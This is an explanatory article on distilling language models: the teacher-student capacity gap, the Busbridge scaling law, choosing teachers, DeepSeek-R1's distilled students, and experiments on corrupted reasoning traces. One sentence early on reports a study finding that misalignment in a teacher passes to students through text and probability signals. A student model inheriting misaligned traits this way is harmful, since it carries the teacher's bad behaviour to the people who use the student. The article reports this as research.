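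*KD4MT* describes how machine translation developers prepare the teacher's text in advance but usually compute its probabilities during training. They do this because probabilities take up more storage than text. Developers can also reuse a saved set of responses to train any number of students. They can't reuse grades this way in on-policy distillation, because each student writes different text and keeps changing as it learns.

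In on-policy distillation, the smaller student model writes the responses and the teacher only grades them, which limits the compute the teacher needs. The teacher can grade a finished response in a single pass, whereas writing one would take a pass for every token. It can also grade a response before it is complete, which let Thinking Machines Lab train on shorter responses than reinforcement learning would have allowed.

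Unwanted traits can pass to the student through any of these signals. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment passed to students through all three, and more strongly through the two that use probabilities than through text.

For many developers, the teacher's owner determines which methods are possible. An interface that returns only text permits text distillation and, if it lets the user supply the beginning of a response, the mixed method in which the teacher finishes a response the student began. According to Yan and colleagues, many closed models also return the probabilities of the tokens they write, which is enough to select solutions by comparing the teacher with the student. But these interfaces typically don't return the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't write, which on-policy distillation needs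 even in the form that takes the least compute.

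## Choosing a teacher the student can learn from

A stronger teacher sometimes produces a weaker student, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) gave a theoretical argument that as the teacher becomes more capable, the student first improves and then gets worse. A developer therefore has to decide how strong the teacher should be, and whether the student would do just as well without one.

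### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied both questions by training hundreds of models and fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. Loss here is cross-entropy on text the model hasn't seen. When it falls by 0.1, the model assigns about 10% more probability to the actual next token on average.

The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and learned from English web text, up to 512 billion tokens of it. The students used probability distillation at a temperature of 1, with no extra training on the real next tokens. There were three sets of experiments:

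- Six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, taught students of many sizes at several computing budgets.
- Four students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters learned from teachers that had used the same computing budget in different ways, some as large models trained on little text and others as small models trained on a lot.
- Ten teachers taught students of five sizes, each with at least four different amounts of text.

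In the second set, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, even if one was much larger, so the law describes a teacher by its loss alone.

It has two parts. The first predicts the loss a model reaches through ordinary training:

*L*₀ = *E* + (*A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β)^γ

The second predicts the loss of a distilled student:

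*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) × *G* × (*A*′ / *N*^α′ + *B*′ / *D*^β′)^γ′

where *G* = [1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| *L*ₛ, *L*ₜ | Loss of the distilled student and of its teacher | |
| *L*₀ | Loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on as many tokens | |
| *N*, *D* | The student's parameters and its training tokens | |
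| *E* | Loss that remains however large the model and its data | 1.220 |
| *A*, α | Effect of size in ordinary training | 3,355 and 0.408 |
| *B*, β | Effect of data in ordinary training | 18,186 and 0.431 |
| γ | Exponent on the two combined | 0.452 |
| *A*′, α′, *B*′, β′, γ′ | The same five quantities for copying a teacher | 2,243; 0.321; 24,181; 0.637; 0.764 |
| *c*₀ | How the copying error changes with the teacher's loss | 2.549 |
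| *d*₁ | Ratio of *L*ₜ to *L*₀ that marks the change between two patterns of learning | 1.315 |
| *c*₁, *f*₁ | How steep and how gradual that change is | 522.6 and 0.090 |

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the teacher's loss, which is the first term of the second formula. Everything after the plus sign is the loss added by imperfect copying. The factor *G* makes this added loss depend on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could reach alone. When the teacher's loss is 80% of the student's, *G* is about 0.83. When the two are equal, *G* is 0.11, and when the teacher's loss is 10% higher, *G* is 0.002, because a student can copy a weak teacher almost exactly.

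Busbridge and colleagues fitted the first formula to 73 ordinary runs and the second to 697 distillation runs. Their predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, even when they fitted the law to weaker students and used it to predict the losses of stronger ones.

### Why a stronger teacher can hurt

Improving the teacher lowers the first term of the formula but raises the second. The table shows how these effects balance for three students, calculated from the published coefficients. The teacher sizes come from the law, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, and the largest teacher is bigger than any model in the study.

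| Student | Ordinary training | Teacher loss 2.3 (1.4 billion) | 2.1 (4.2 billion) | 2.0 (7.8 billion) | 1.9 (16 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 million parameters, 128 billion tokens | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| 1 billion parameters, 512 billion tokens | 2.16 | 2.30 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.16 |

The smallest student does best with a teacher whose loss is about 2.2, and with the strongest teacher it does no better than with ordinary training. These differences are about as large as the law's 1% error, so we can't tell from the table exactly which teacher is best. But Busbridge and colleagues saw the same pattern in the students they actually trained. The table also suggests that a much too weak teacher does more harm than a somewhat too strong one, at least for a student with plenty of data.

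They attribute the gap to learning capacity, meaning both what a model can represent and how well training finds it. They support this with a simple mathematical model in which the task is a sum of components. The teacher can represent more of the components than the student can, but the total size of the weights it assigns to them is limited.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has nine components, each with a true weight of 1, and that the square root of a model's summed squared weights can't exceed 2. A teacher that can represent only four components gives each its full weight of 1 and misses the other five, so its error is √5, or 2.24. A teacher that can represent all nine must reduce every weight to 2/3 to stay within the limit, but its error is only 1. A student that can represent only four components copies the weights its teacher gives them. Its error is 2.24 with the weaker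 teacher and √(4/9 + 5), or 2.33, with the stronger one. The student does worse with the stronger teacher because that teacher reduced the weights on the four components the student can use to make room for the other five.

Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks trained on an artificial puzzle with easy and hard cases. A student of fixed size improved and then got worse as they made the teacher wider. The same thing happened when they trained a teacher of fixed size on more data, so the teacher's size alone can't be the cause. In the language models, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew with every improvement in the teacher, so stronger teachers were always harder to copy.

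A student sometimes beat its teacher when it was larger than the teacher and had enough computing power, though only with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters. As such a student trained on more of the teacher's output, its loss rose back towards the teacher's. A larger student can represent anything its teacher can, so with enough examples it also learns to reproduce the teacher's errors. It is not known why the student does better at first. The fitted formula can't reproduce the effect, because it adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss and so always predicts a student slightly worse than its teacher.

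### When to distil and when to train directly

Busbridge and colleagues use this law to determine when to distil. They recommend distilling only if a teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's computing power or data is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With unlimited data, a distilled student can at best match one trained without a teacher, and only if it has the best possible teacher.

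If a developer distils a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens from a teacher with a loss of 2.1, the law predicts a loss of 2.29 for the student. This should be compared with ordinary training that uses the same total computation, and that total depends on which computation the developer has to do. The estimates below assume about two operations per parameter to run a model on one token and six to train it, a rough rule that Busbridge and colleagues refine for small models.

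| What the developer pays for | Total operations | Tokens for ordinary training | Loss from ordinary training | Loss from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student only | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.29 |
| Also running a 2-billion-parameter teacher | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 33 billion | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| Also running a 4.2-billion-parameter teacher | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 48 billion | 2.29 | 2.29 |
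| Also training the 4.2-billion-parameter teacher | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 400 billion | 2.17 | 2.29 |

Distillation is clearly the better choice if the developer already has the teacher's probabilities, for example because they were saved for an earlier student. That advantage disappears if the developer has to run the larger teacher to get them. If the developer also has to train the teacher, distillation is a poor choice for a single student.

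Both teachers have the same predicted loss, but the smaller one needs about 270 billion training tokens to reach it, compared with 84 billion for the larger. The smaller teacher takes less compute to run, so Busbridge and colleagues recommend training a small teacher for longer than usual when that compute matters. When most of the compute goes to training the teacher, they recommend the usual balance of size and data.

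The comparison changes if text is scarcer than computing power. Developers who have only 20 billion tokens and don't want to repeat them can't use the computing power they save to train on more text, so the choice is between 2.29 and 2.37 whichever teacher is used. With 512 billion tokens, the results are effectively tied, at 2.17 with the same teacher and 2.16 with ordinary training.

Storing only part of the teacher's distribution to save money can also cancel the benefit. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the 128 most likely tokens, the student's loss rose by 0.11, more than the 0.08 gain in the first row of the table. Giving ordinary training a 30% weight in the loss brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of full distillation.

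The finding that ordinary training eventually catches up conflicts with earlier work on images, where very long distillation worked best. Busbridge and colleagues aren't sure why, but they note that the image models saw a limited set of pictures many times, while their own students mostly saw new text.

### A teacher two and a half times the student's size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, propose a much simpler rule: the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. Using small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, they made each student by pruning its teacher (removing the parts that contribute least), then distilled the teacher into what was left. For a student of any given size, performance rose, levelled off and then fell as the teacher grew. A straight line fitted the best pairings of teacher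 and student sizes with an R² of 0.9957, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The rule is less exact than that figure suggests. The search for the best teacher was coarse, because it covered only four sizes of GPT-2 and six of Pythia. Pruning also removes a larger share of a larger teacher to produce a student of the same size. A 3-billion-parameter student keeps about 43% of a 7-billion-parameter teacher but only 23% of a 13-billion-parameter one, so some of the apparent capacity gap may be damage from pruning.

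Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on that pair. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the student from the smaller teacher scored 28.5% and the student from the larger one scored 26.8%. Both scores are close to chance, so the difference is weak evidence. The gap was larger on DROP, a reading test, where the smaller teacher's student scored 22.5 and the larger teacher's student scored 18.9.

Busbridge and colleagues regard the linear rule as a special case of their own law. If every teacher has the usual balance of size and training data, its size determines its loss, so a rule based on size can replace one based on loss. Under both rules, then, a given student has a best teacher, which should be stronger for a larger student.

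The scaling law and the results from pruned students suggest different ratios of teacher size to student size. For a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 512 billion tokens, the scaling law's best teacher has a loss of about 2.0, which corresponds to about 8 billion parameters, eight times the student's size. With a 2.5-billion-parameter teacher given the usual amount of training, the student's predicted loss is 2.22, worse than the 2.16 from training without distillation. The pruned students started with their teachers' weights and learned partly from real next tokens, which may explain the difference. A ratio of 2.5 is a reasonable starting point for a student pruned from its teacher, but there is little reason to use it for a student trained from scratch.

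### Small students and strong reasoners

Both laws concern general language modelling. Most of the models Busbridge and colleagues trained scored close to chance on mathematics problems, so their law can't show how well a student learns to reason. They also weren't certain that it applies to text distillation, the usual way to teach reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the capacity gap might matter less there, since written text contains much less information than the teacher's full distribution.

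A capacity gap appears with text too. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared two teachers of the same size, one that wrote long reasoning traces (the step-by-step working before an answer) with a good deal of reflection and one that wrote short traces. They also compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

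| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
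| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

All five students of 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces than with long ones, which is fairly strong evidence against using long traces for small students. The evidence against large teachers is weaker, because only the two smallest students did clearly worse with the large teacher. Several of the differences between large and small teachers are about 0.7 points. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it would move the average by about that much.

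Here too, the gap depends on more than size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspected that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher. This fits the view that the capacity gap is a difference in learning capacity. They also found that training on long traces or a large teacher's solutions mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "but", so a small student may learn a strong reasoner's style more readily than its reasoning.

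Their remedy was to mix the data. When one fifth of the solutions were long and the rest short, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone. Mixing a large and a small teacher's solutions in the same proportions gave 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone. One fifth was the best of the proportions they tried with this student on these tests, so the scores may overstate the benefit of mixing. Mixing long and short solutions helped the Llama student of the same size less, raising its score from 33.1 to 35.1.

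### Prefix recovery

These experiments compare whole datasets, and a developer learns the answer only after training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a test that looks at individual solutions beforehand. It measures whether the student can finish a correct solution that someone else has started:

1. Take a solution whose final answer a checking program has confirmed.
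2. Cut it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its tokens.
3. Have the student, before any distillation, write four continuations from each cut.
4. Check the final answer of all twelve.
5. Divide the number of correct answers by twelve. The result is the solution's prefix recovery for that student.

If a student succeeds once from the first cut, twice from the second and all four times from the third, its recovery is 7/12, or 58%. Success only from the last cut suggests that the student can do the final calculation but not an earlier step, while failure from all three suggests that the whole approach is too hard for it. With only twelve attempts, the recovery for a single solution has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, so an average over many solutions is more reliable.

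Li, Guo and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 solutions and three Qwen3 students. Half were "fragile" solutions, meaning the smallest student had trouble with them, and half were "robust". In a separate experiment, they trained four students with reverse KL, each with the next larger model in the family as its teacher, and measured the change in accuracy on competition mathematics (OlympiadBench) and programming (HumanEval).

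| Student | Recovery, all | Fragile | Robust | Mathematics, change in points | Programming, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71% | 48% | 94% | +4.3 | +3.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 73% | 98% | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 billion | 92% | 85% | 99% | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| 8 billion | | | | −1.0 | +0.6 |

For the smallest student, the difference between fragile and robust solutions fell from 66 percentage points after a quarter of the solution to 23 after three quarters, so much of the difficulty was in the earlier steps.

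Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that matching the teacher's probabilities helps most when a student can continue some correct solutions and not others. Larger students can continue nearly all of them, so they have less to gain. The researchers also measured how much the updates from text distillation and reverse KL conflict on each solution. For the smallest student, the two conflicted more on solutions with low recovery (a correlation of −0.52 with an 8-billion-parameter teacher). For the 4-billion-parameter student, the correlation was only −0.08. Replacing the 8-billion teacher with a 4-billion one barely changed which solutions caused the most conflict for the smallest student, so the difficulty seems to depend mainly on the student.

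Some of the decline in gains could be due to a difference in training method. The two smaller students trained in full, while the two larger ones trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. The programming gains are also small, at six, four, three and one of 164 problems, and each comes from a single training run. The smallest student's results determined which solutions counted as fragile, so the difference between the two groups would probably be smaller for any other student.

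Another experiment supports the main claim more directly. On the StepHard test, reverse KL beat text distillation by 15.8 points when the training solutions were fragile and by 8.8 points when they were not. This is a reason to use recovery to decide which students and solutions warrant probability distillation. Recovery is untested as a way to choose between teachers, and Li, Guo and colleagues leave a rule for selecting solutions to future work.

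### Comparing teachers before training

*In Good GRACEs* (2025), by Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues, introduces a score called GRACE for choosing a teacher. The score combines how diverse a teacher's solutions are with how well they suit the student, judged from the gradients (the changes that training on the solutions would make to the student's parameters). Across teachers, GRACE tracked the student's final accuracy on mathematics more closely than either the teacher's own accuracy or the student's initial loss on the teacher's text did. Choosing a teacher by GRACE instead of using the best-performing one improved the student by 7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and by 2% on the harder MATH set. The score also helps to choose a sampling temperature for a given teacher, or the best teacher below a certain size.

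A developer can compare candidate teachers without generating a full dataset from each. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) uses 200 solutions from each teacher, averages a measure called the Rank-Surprisal Ratio over them for the intended student, and picks the teacher with the best average. Students trained by the chosen teachers performed nearly as well as those trained by the best teachers, and better than those whose teachers were picked by other methods.

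Choosing a single teacher may also be unnecessary. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) selected among three teachers' solutions to each problem, using the probability the student gave them before training. A 32-billion-parameter student reached 72.6% accuracy when the steps were scored locally, 63.2% when whole solutions were scored, and 71.9% when it trained on everything from the best single teacher. Selecting with local scoring therefore beat the best single teacher by less than a point, while selecting with whole-solution scoring did almost nine points worse than that teacher.

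## Teaching reasoning with the teacher's written solutions

Developers commonly teach small models to reason by training them on reasoning traces that a larger model wrote. The method became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 along with six smaller students. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they trained the students with ordinary text distillation.

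### How DeepSeek produced the traces

Guo and colleagues began with reinforcement learning rather than solutions written by people, because people often leave out the checking and rethinking that led them to an answer. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, problems with checkable answers, sampled 16 solutions to each and rewarded the correct ones. To decide how strongly to reinforce each solution, they subtracted the group's average reward from that solution's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a correct solution counts for more when correct solutions are rare. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

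These solutions were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. The team went from there to the finished students in five steps:

1. They collected a few thousand problems that this first model had solved correctly, and had annotators and another language model rewrite the solutions in a readable style. They fine-tuned on these and then ran another round of reinforcement learning.
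2. The resulting model wrote several solutions to each of a much larger set of problems.
3. The team kept only solutions with correct final answers, which they checked by fixed rules or by asking another model to compare them with a reference answer. They also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 solutions were left.
4. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
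5. They fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on the combined set. They skipped reinforcement learning for the students, although they thought it could have improved them substantially.

The last column below is calculated from the first two.

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens per sample | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
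| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The full set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. So little of it is science that the students' science scores presumably depend on what Qwen and Llama had already learned and on any reasoning methods that carried over from mathematics and code.

An intermediate version of R1, slightly weaker than the final one, generated the traces. The final R1 was trained on the same 800,000 samples before a last round of reinforcement learning.

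### How much of R1 the students kept

The table gives each student's score and, in brackets, its retention relative to the final R1. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. All scores are percentages, and all except those in the last row are from early 2025.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
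|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, final | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Version that wrote the traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 (36%) | 83.9 (86%) | 33.8 (47%) | 16.9 (26%) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 (70%) | 92.8 (95%) | 49.1 (69%) | 37.6 (57%) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 (63%) | 89.1 (92%) | 49.0 (69%) | 39.6 (60%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 (87%) | 93.9 (97%) | 59.1 (83%) | 53.1 (81%) |
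| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 (91%) | 94.3 (97%) | 62.1 (87%) | 57.2 (87%) |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 (88%) | 94.5 (97%) | 65.2 (91%) | 57.5 (87%) |
| Yan and colleagues' student, 4 billion (2026) | 88.5 | | 68.4 | 69.3 |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter on programming, so MATH-500 alone overstates how much of the teacher's ability it retained. It kept 47% of the teacher's score on GPQA, a science test, but that figure is also too high because the questions have four options and guessing would earn 25 points. Subtracting those points from both models' scores lowers the figure to 19%.

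Retention on the easy test misleads in another way. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested the ordinary chat version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 84.8% on MATH-500. With those as the starting scores, DeepSeek's 32-billion student closed about 89% of the gap on AIME and 76% on MATH-500, so the test with the higher retention is the one where distillation closed less of the gap. (This is a rough comparison, since the scores come from two different teams.)

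Some of the loss is in reliability, because the 7-billion-parameter student could often find the right answer but not every time. It solved 55.5% of the AIME problems in a single attempt. When it tried each problem 64 times and its most common answer counted, it solved 83.3%, or 25 of the 30, while R1 reached 86.7% with the same kind of voting. But R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so if the traces are equally long, 64 attempts by the student take about twelve times the computation of one attempt by R1. By the same count, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student does more computation per token than R1, though it needs less memory.

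The last row shows how quickly a newer student surpassed these results. In January 2026, Yan and colleagues reported that their 4-billion-parameter student, trained on 448,000 samples from gpt-oss-120b, outscored R1 itself on AIME 2024 and all six of R1's students on GPQA Diamond. By their own assessment, it had the best results of any open model of its size. Their student started from a newer and stronger model, and the AIME 2024 problems had been public for well over a year, so we can't credit the whole improvement to better distillation. The LiveCodeBench figures may also come from different editions of that test.

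Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution more generally, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, that two released reasoning models may differ in training, reasoning style and computation per question all at once, so the gap between their scores has no single explanation. Even the same model can score quite differently in two reports. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's comparison and 33.3% in the one by Li, Cao and colleagues. This difference of five problems is larger than many of the effects in this field.

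### Distillation or reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues tested whether a small model could learn through reinforcement learning, as the teacher had. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model this way on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, then compared it with the distilled student of the same size.

| 32-billion Qwen model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
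|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled student scored higher than the other model on every test. Voting didn't close the gap, which suggests that the other model had no workable approach to some of the problems the distilled student could solve.

This is good evidence for a developer who already has access to a strong teacher, but weaker evidence about the two methods in general, because the comparison leaves out the computation that went into R1 and the reinforcement learning result comes from one recipe in early 2025. Guo and colleagues recommend distillation as the economical way to build a small model, but expect that progress beyond the best existing models will still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

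Their other attempts show how much reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. Early on, they tried it with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion one, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both became repetitive as their answers got longer. A 7-billion Qwen model already specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion student scored far higher, at 55.5%, though it started from a newer Qwen model.

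Later work treats the two methods more as successive stages than as alternatives. In the Qwen team's experiment, described earlier, reinforcement learning improved a student that had already trained on its teacher's text, which supports DeepSeek's guess that its own students had room to improve. On-policy distillation improved the same student more and used less compute. So a teacher is still useful after the first round of distillation, if the developer can get its probabilities and afford to run it.

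### How many solutions, and which ones

A student can learn the basic skill from fewer samples than the 800,000 DeepSeek used. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 17,000 of R1's solutions. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 84.8% to 90.8% on MATH-500. With about 2% as many samples, it improved 72% as much as DeepSeek's student on AIME and 63% as much on MATH-500.

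More data helps, but with diminishing returns. When the same team used QwQ as the teacher, going from 7,000 solutions to 17,000 gave no consistent improvement. Yan and colleagues found something similar with a stronger student. Doubling their varied, high-temperature mathematics solutions from 50,000 to 100,000 left the AIME 2024 score unchanged at 83.1%, although the AIME 2025 score rose by 2.8 points. When they doubled the data for every subject in a mixed dataset, the programming score rose from 47.3% to 51.3%, but the science score did not improve. They used about 105,000 mathematics questions for their final model because larger sets added little.

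Some open projects have trained on very small, carefully chosen sets. LIMO, in its second version, used 800 solutions. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIMO's developers found this was enough for a model that already had the knowledge it needed, but that models of around 7 billion parameters did poorly with the same method. This fits the view that a few hundred solutions mostly prompt a model to use knowledge it already has. A small model has less to draw on, and may need many more examples or simpler ones. The OpenThoughts project instead used 1.2 million examples.

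Developers generally prefer hard questions. Li, Cao and colleagues used a language model to rate the difficulty of each problem and dropped the easier ones from several of their sources. Yan and colleagues favoured science questions with long example answers, and they list the s1 project among those that select for difficulty or length. The benefit of this practice is less well established than its use. Li, Cao and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that hard problems help and did not test it in their own experiments.

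A developer who wants hard problems in the training set has reason to sample several solutions to each. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 20% of the time and the developer keeps only correct solutions. With one sample, the problem has an 80% chance of dropping out, so sampling once per problem would leave mostly problems the teacher usually solves. With eight samples, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Several samples also let the developer choose between correct solutions.

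Filtering solutions by their final answer matters less than one might expect. Li, Cao and colleagues trained one student on 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ and another on about the same number of solutions with wrong final answers. The student averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests before training, 66.3% after training on correct solutions, and 63.1% after training on wrong ones. Training on wrong solutions therefore produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. A long solution can contain thousands of sensible tokens and still end in a wrong answer because of one slip near the end. The wrong solutions probably also came from harder questions, which may have offset some of the harm from their errors. Checking answers is still worthwhile when it is easy, but developers can also use distillation in fields where answers can't be checked.

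### Damaging the traces on purpose

To find out what a student learns from wrong solutions, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the 4,618 correct solutions in two ways. They damaged the content by replacing some of the digits at random or by removing sentences containing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". To damage the structure, they used another model to divide each trace into steps, with a new step at each backtrack, check or change of direction. They then shuffled some steps, deleted some, or inserted steps where they didn't belong. In all the structural tests, they left the final write-up after the trace intact.

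The last column is the student's improvement as a share of the 12.1 points it gained from undamaged solutions. (The published table gives the untrained student's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2, and the shares use that figure.)

| Training solutions | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 73% |
| 20% of digits random | 64.5 | 85% |
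| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | None; 51 points worse than untrained |
| 20% of "wait" sentences removed | 62.3 | 67% |
| 50% removed | 65.9 | 97% |
| All removed | 63.0 | 72% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 67% |
| 67% shuffled | 57.2 | 25% |
| All shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 67% |
| 67% deleted | 53.5 | None; slightly worse than untrained |
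| All deleted | 49.5 | None; 5 points worse |
| 33% extra steps inserted | 63.7 | 78% |
| 67% inserted | 52.0 | None; 2 points worse |
| All inserted | 44.5 | None; 10 points worse |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the student learns from the structure of a trace, and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. Their evidence for structure is strong. Disturbing two thirds of the steps removed at least three quarters of the benefit, whichever method they used. Training on the polished solution alone, without the trace, made the student worse than no training at all, so the working before the answer must contain something that a clean explanation doesn't.

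The claim that content hardly matters needs qualification. Shuffling or deleting a third of the steps, the lightest level of damage, lowered scores by 4.0 points, about the same as randomising 70% of the digits. The results are also noisy. Removing 20% of the "wait" sentences appeared to do more harm than removing all of them, which makes little sense. The difference between removing 20% and 50% was 3.6 points, more than the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong answers.

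Simple arithmetic may explain why randomizing 70% of the digits does little harm, while randomizing all of them makes the student's performance collapse. With 70% randomized, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time at each position (30% from the untouched digits, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that matched those frequencies and then always wrote its most likely token would still write the correct digit. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the student can't learn from them which one is correct. If this explanation is right, the student copes with corrupted content because the errors average out, not because it ignores the content. Consistent errors, such as a teacher always making the same mistake, wouldn't average out.

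One detail from the experiment is useful to anyone judging a student by reading its answers. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used reflective phrases 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much. It was no more accurate. Long answers full of second thoughts are therefore poor evidence that a student has learned to reason. (A model's owner could also exploit this sensitivity, by rewriting traces to hinder copying.)

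Li, Cao and colleagues offer another reason to think that students learn a way of working more than new facts. They repeated their training with LoRA, changing fewer than 5% of the parameters, and the students did about as well as those whose parameters were all trained. Earlier researchers had found LoRA much weaker than full training at teaching knowledge, so its success here suggests that the students had little new knowledge to store. The evidence is indirect and comes from a 32-billion-parameter student that had already learned a lot of mathematics.

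### Tracing each sentence to its source

Damaging the training data shows what a student needs, but not what it does when it meets a new problem. It could follow its teacher, or it could fall back on its old habits. Liu and colleagues developed a way to check this sentence by sentence:

1. The distilled student answers test questions that it didn't see in training.
2. A program splits each answer into sentences.
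3. The researchers run the finished answer through the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student, and record the probability that each gives to every token.
4. They take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each sentence. If a three-token sentence has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its score is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6.
5. They classify the sentence by comparing the three models' scores.

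Comparing whole sentences also works even when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. The table shows the four classes with invented scores, where differences of up to 0.05 are negligible and differences above 0.1 are large.

| Class | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | Both models already wrote this way |
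| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 | It came mainly from the teacher |
| Student | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | It is an old habit of the student |
| Boosted | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Both could write it, and distillation made it more likely |

They applied this to two DeepSeek-trained students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to the larger LIMO model, using AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. On average, more than 70% of the sentences at each position were teacher or boosted sentences, so the students had not simply reverted to their behaviour before distillation. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models were analysing the question and planning what to do.

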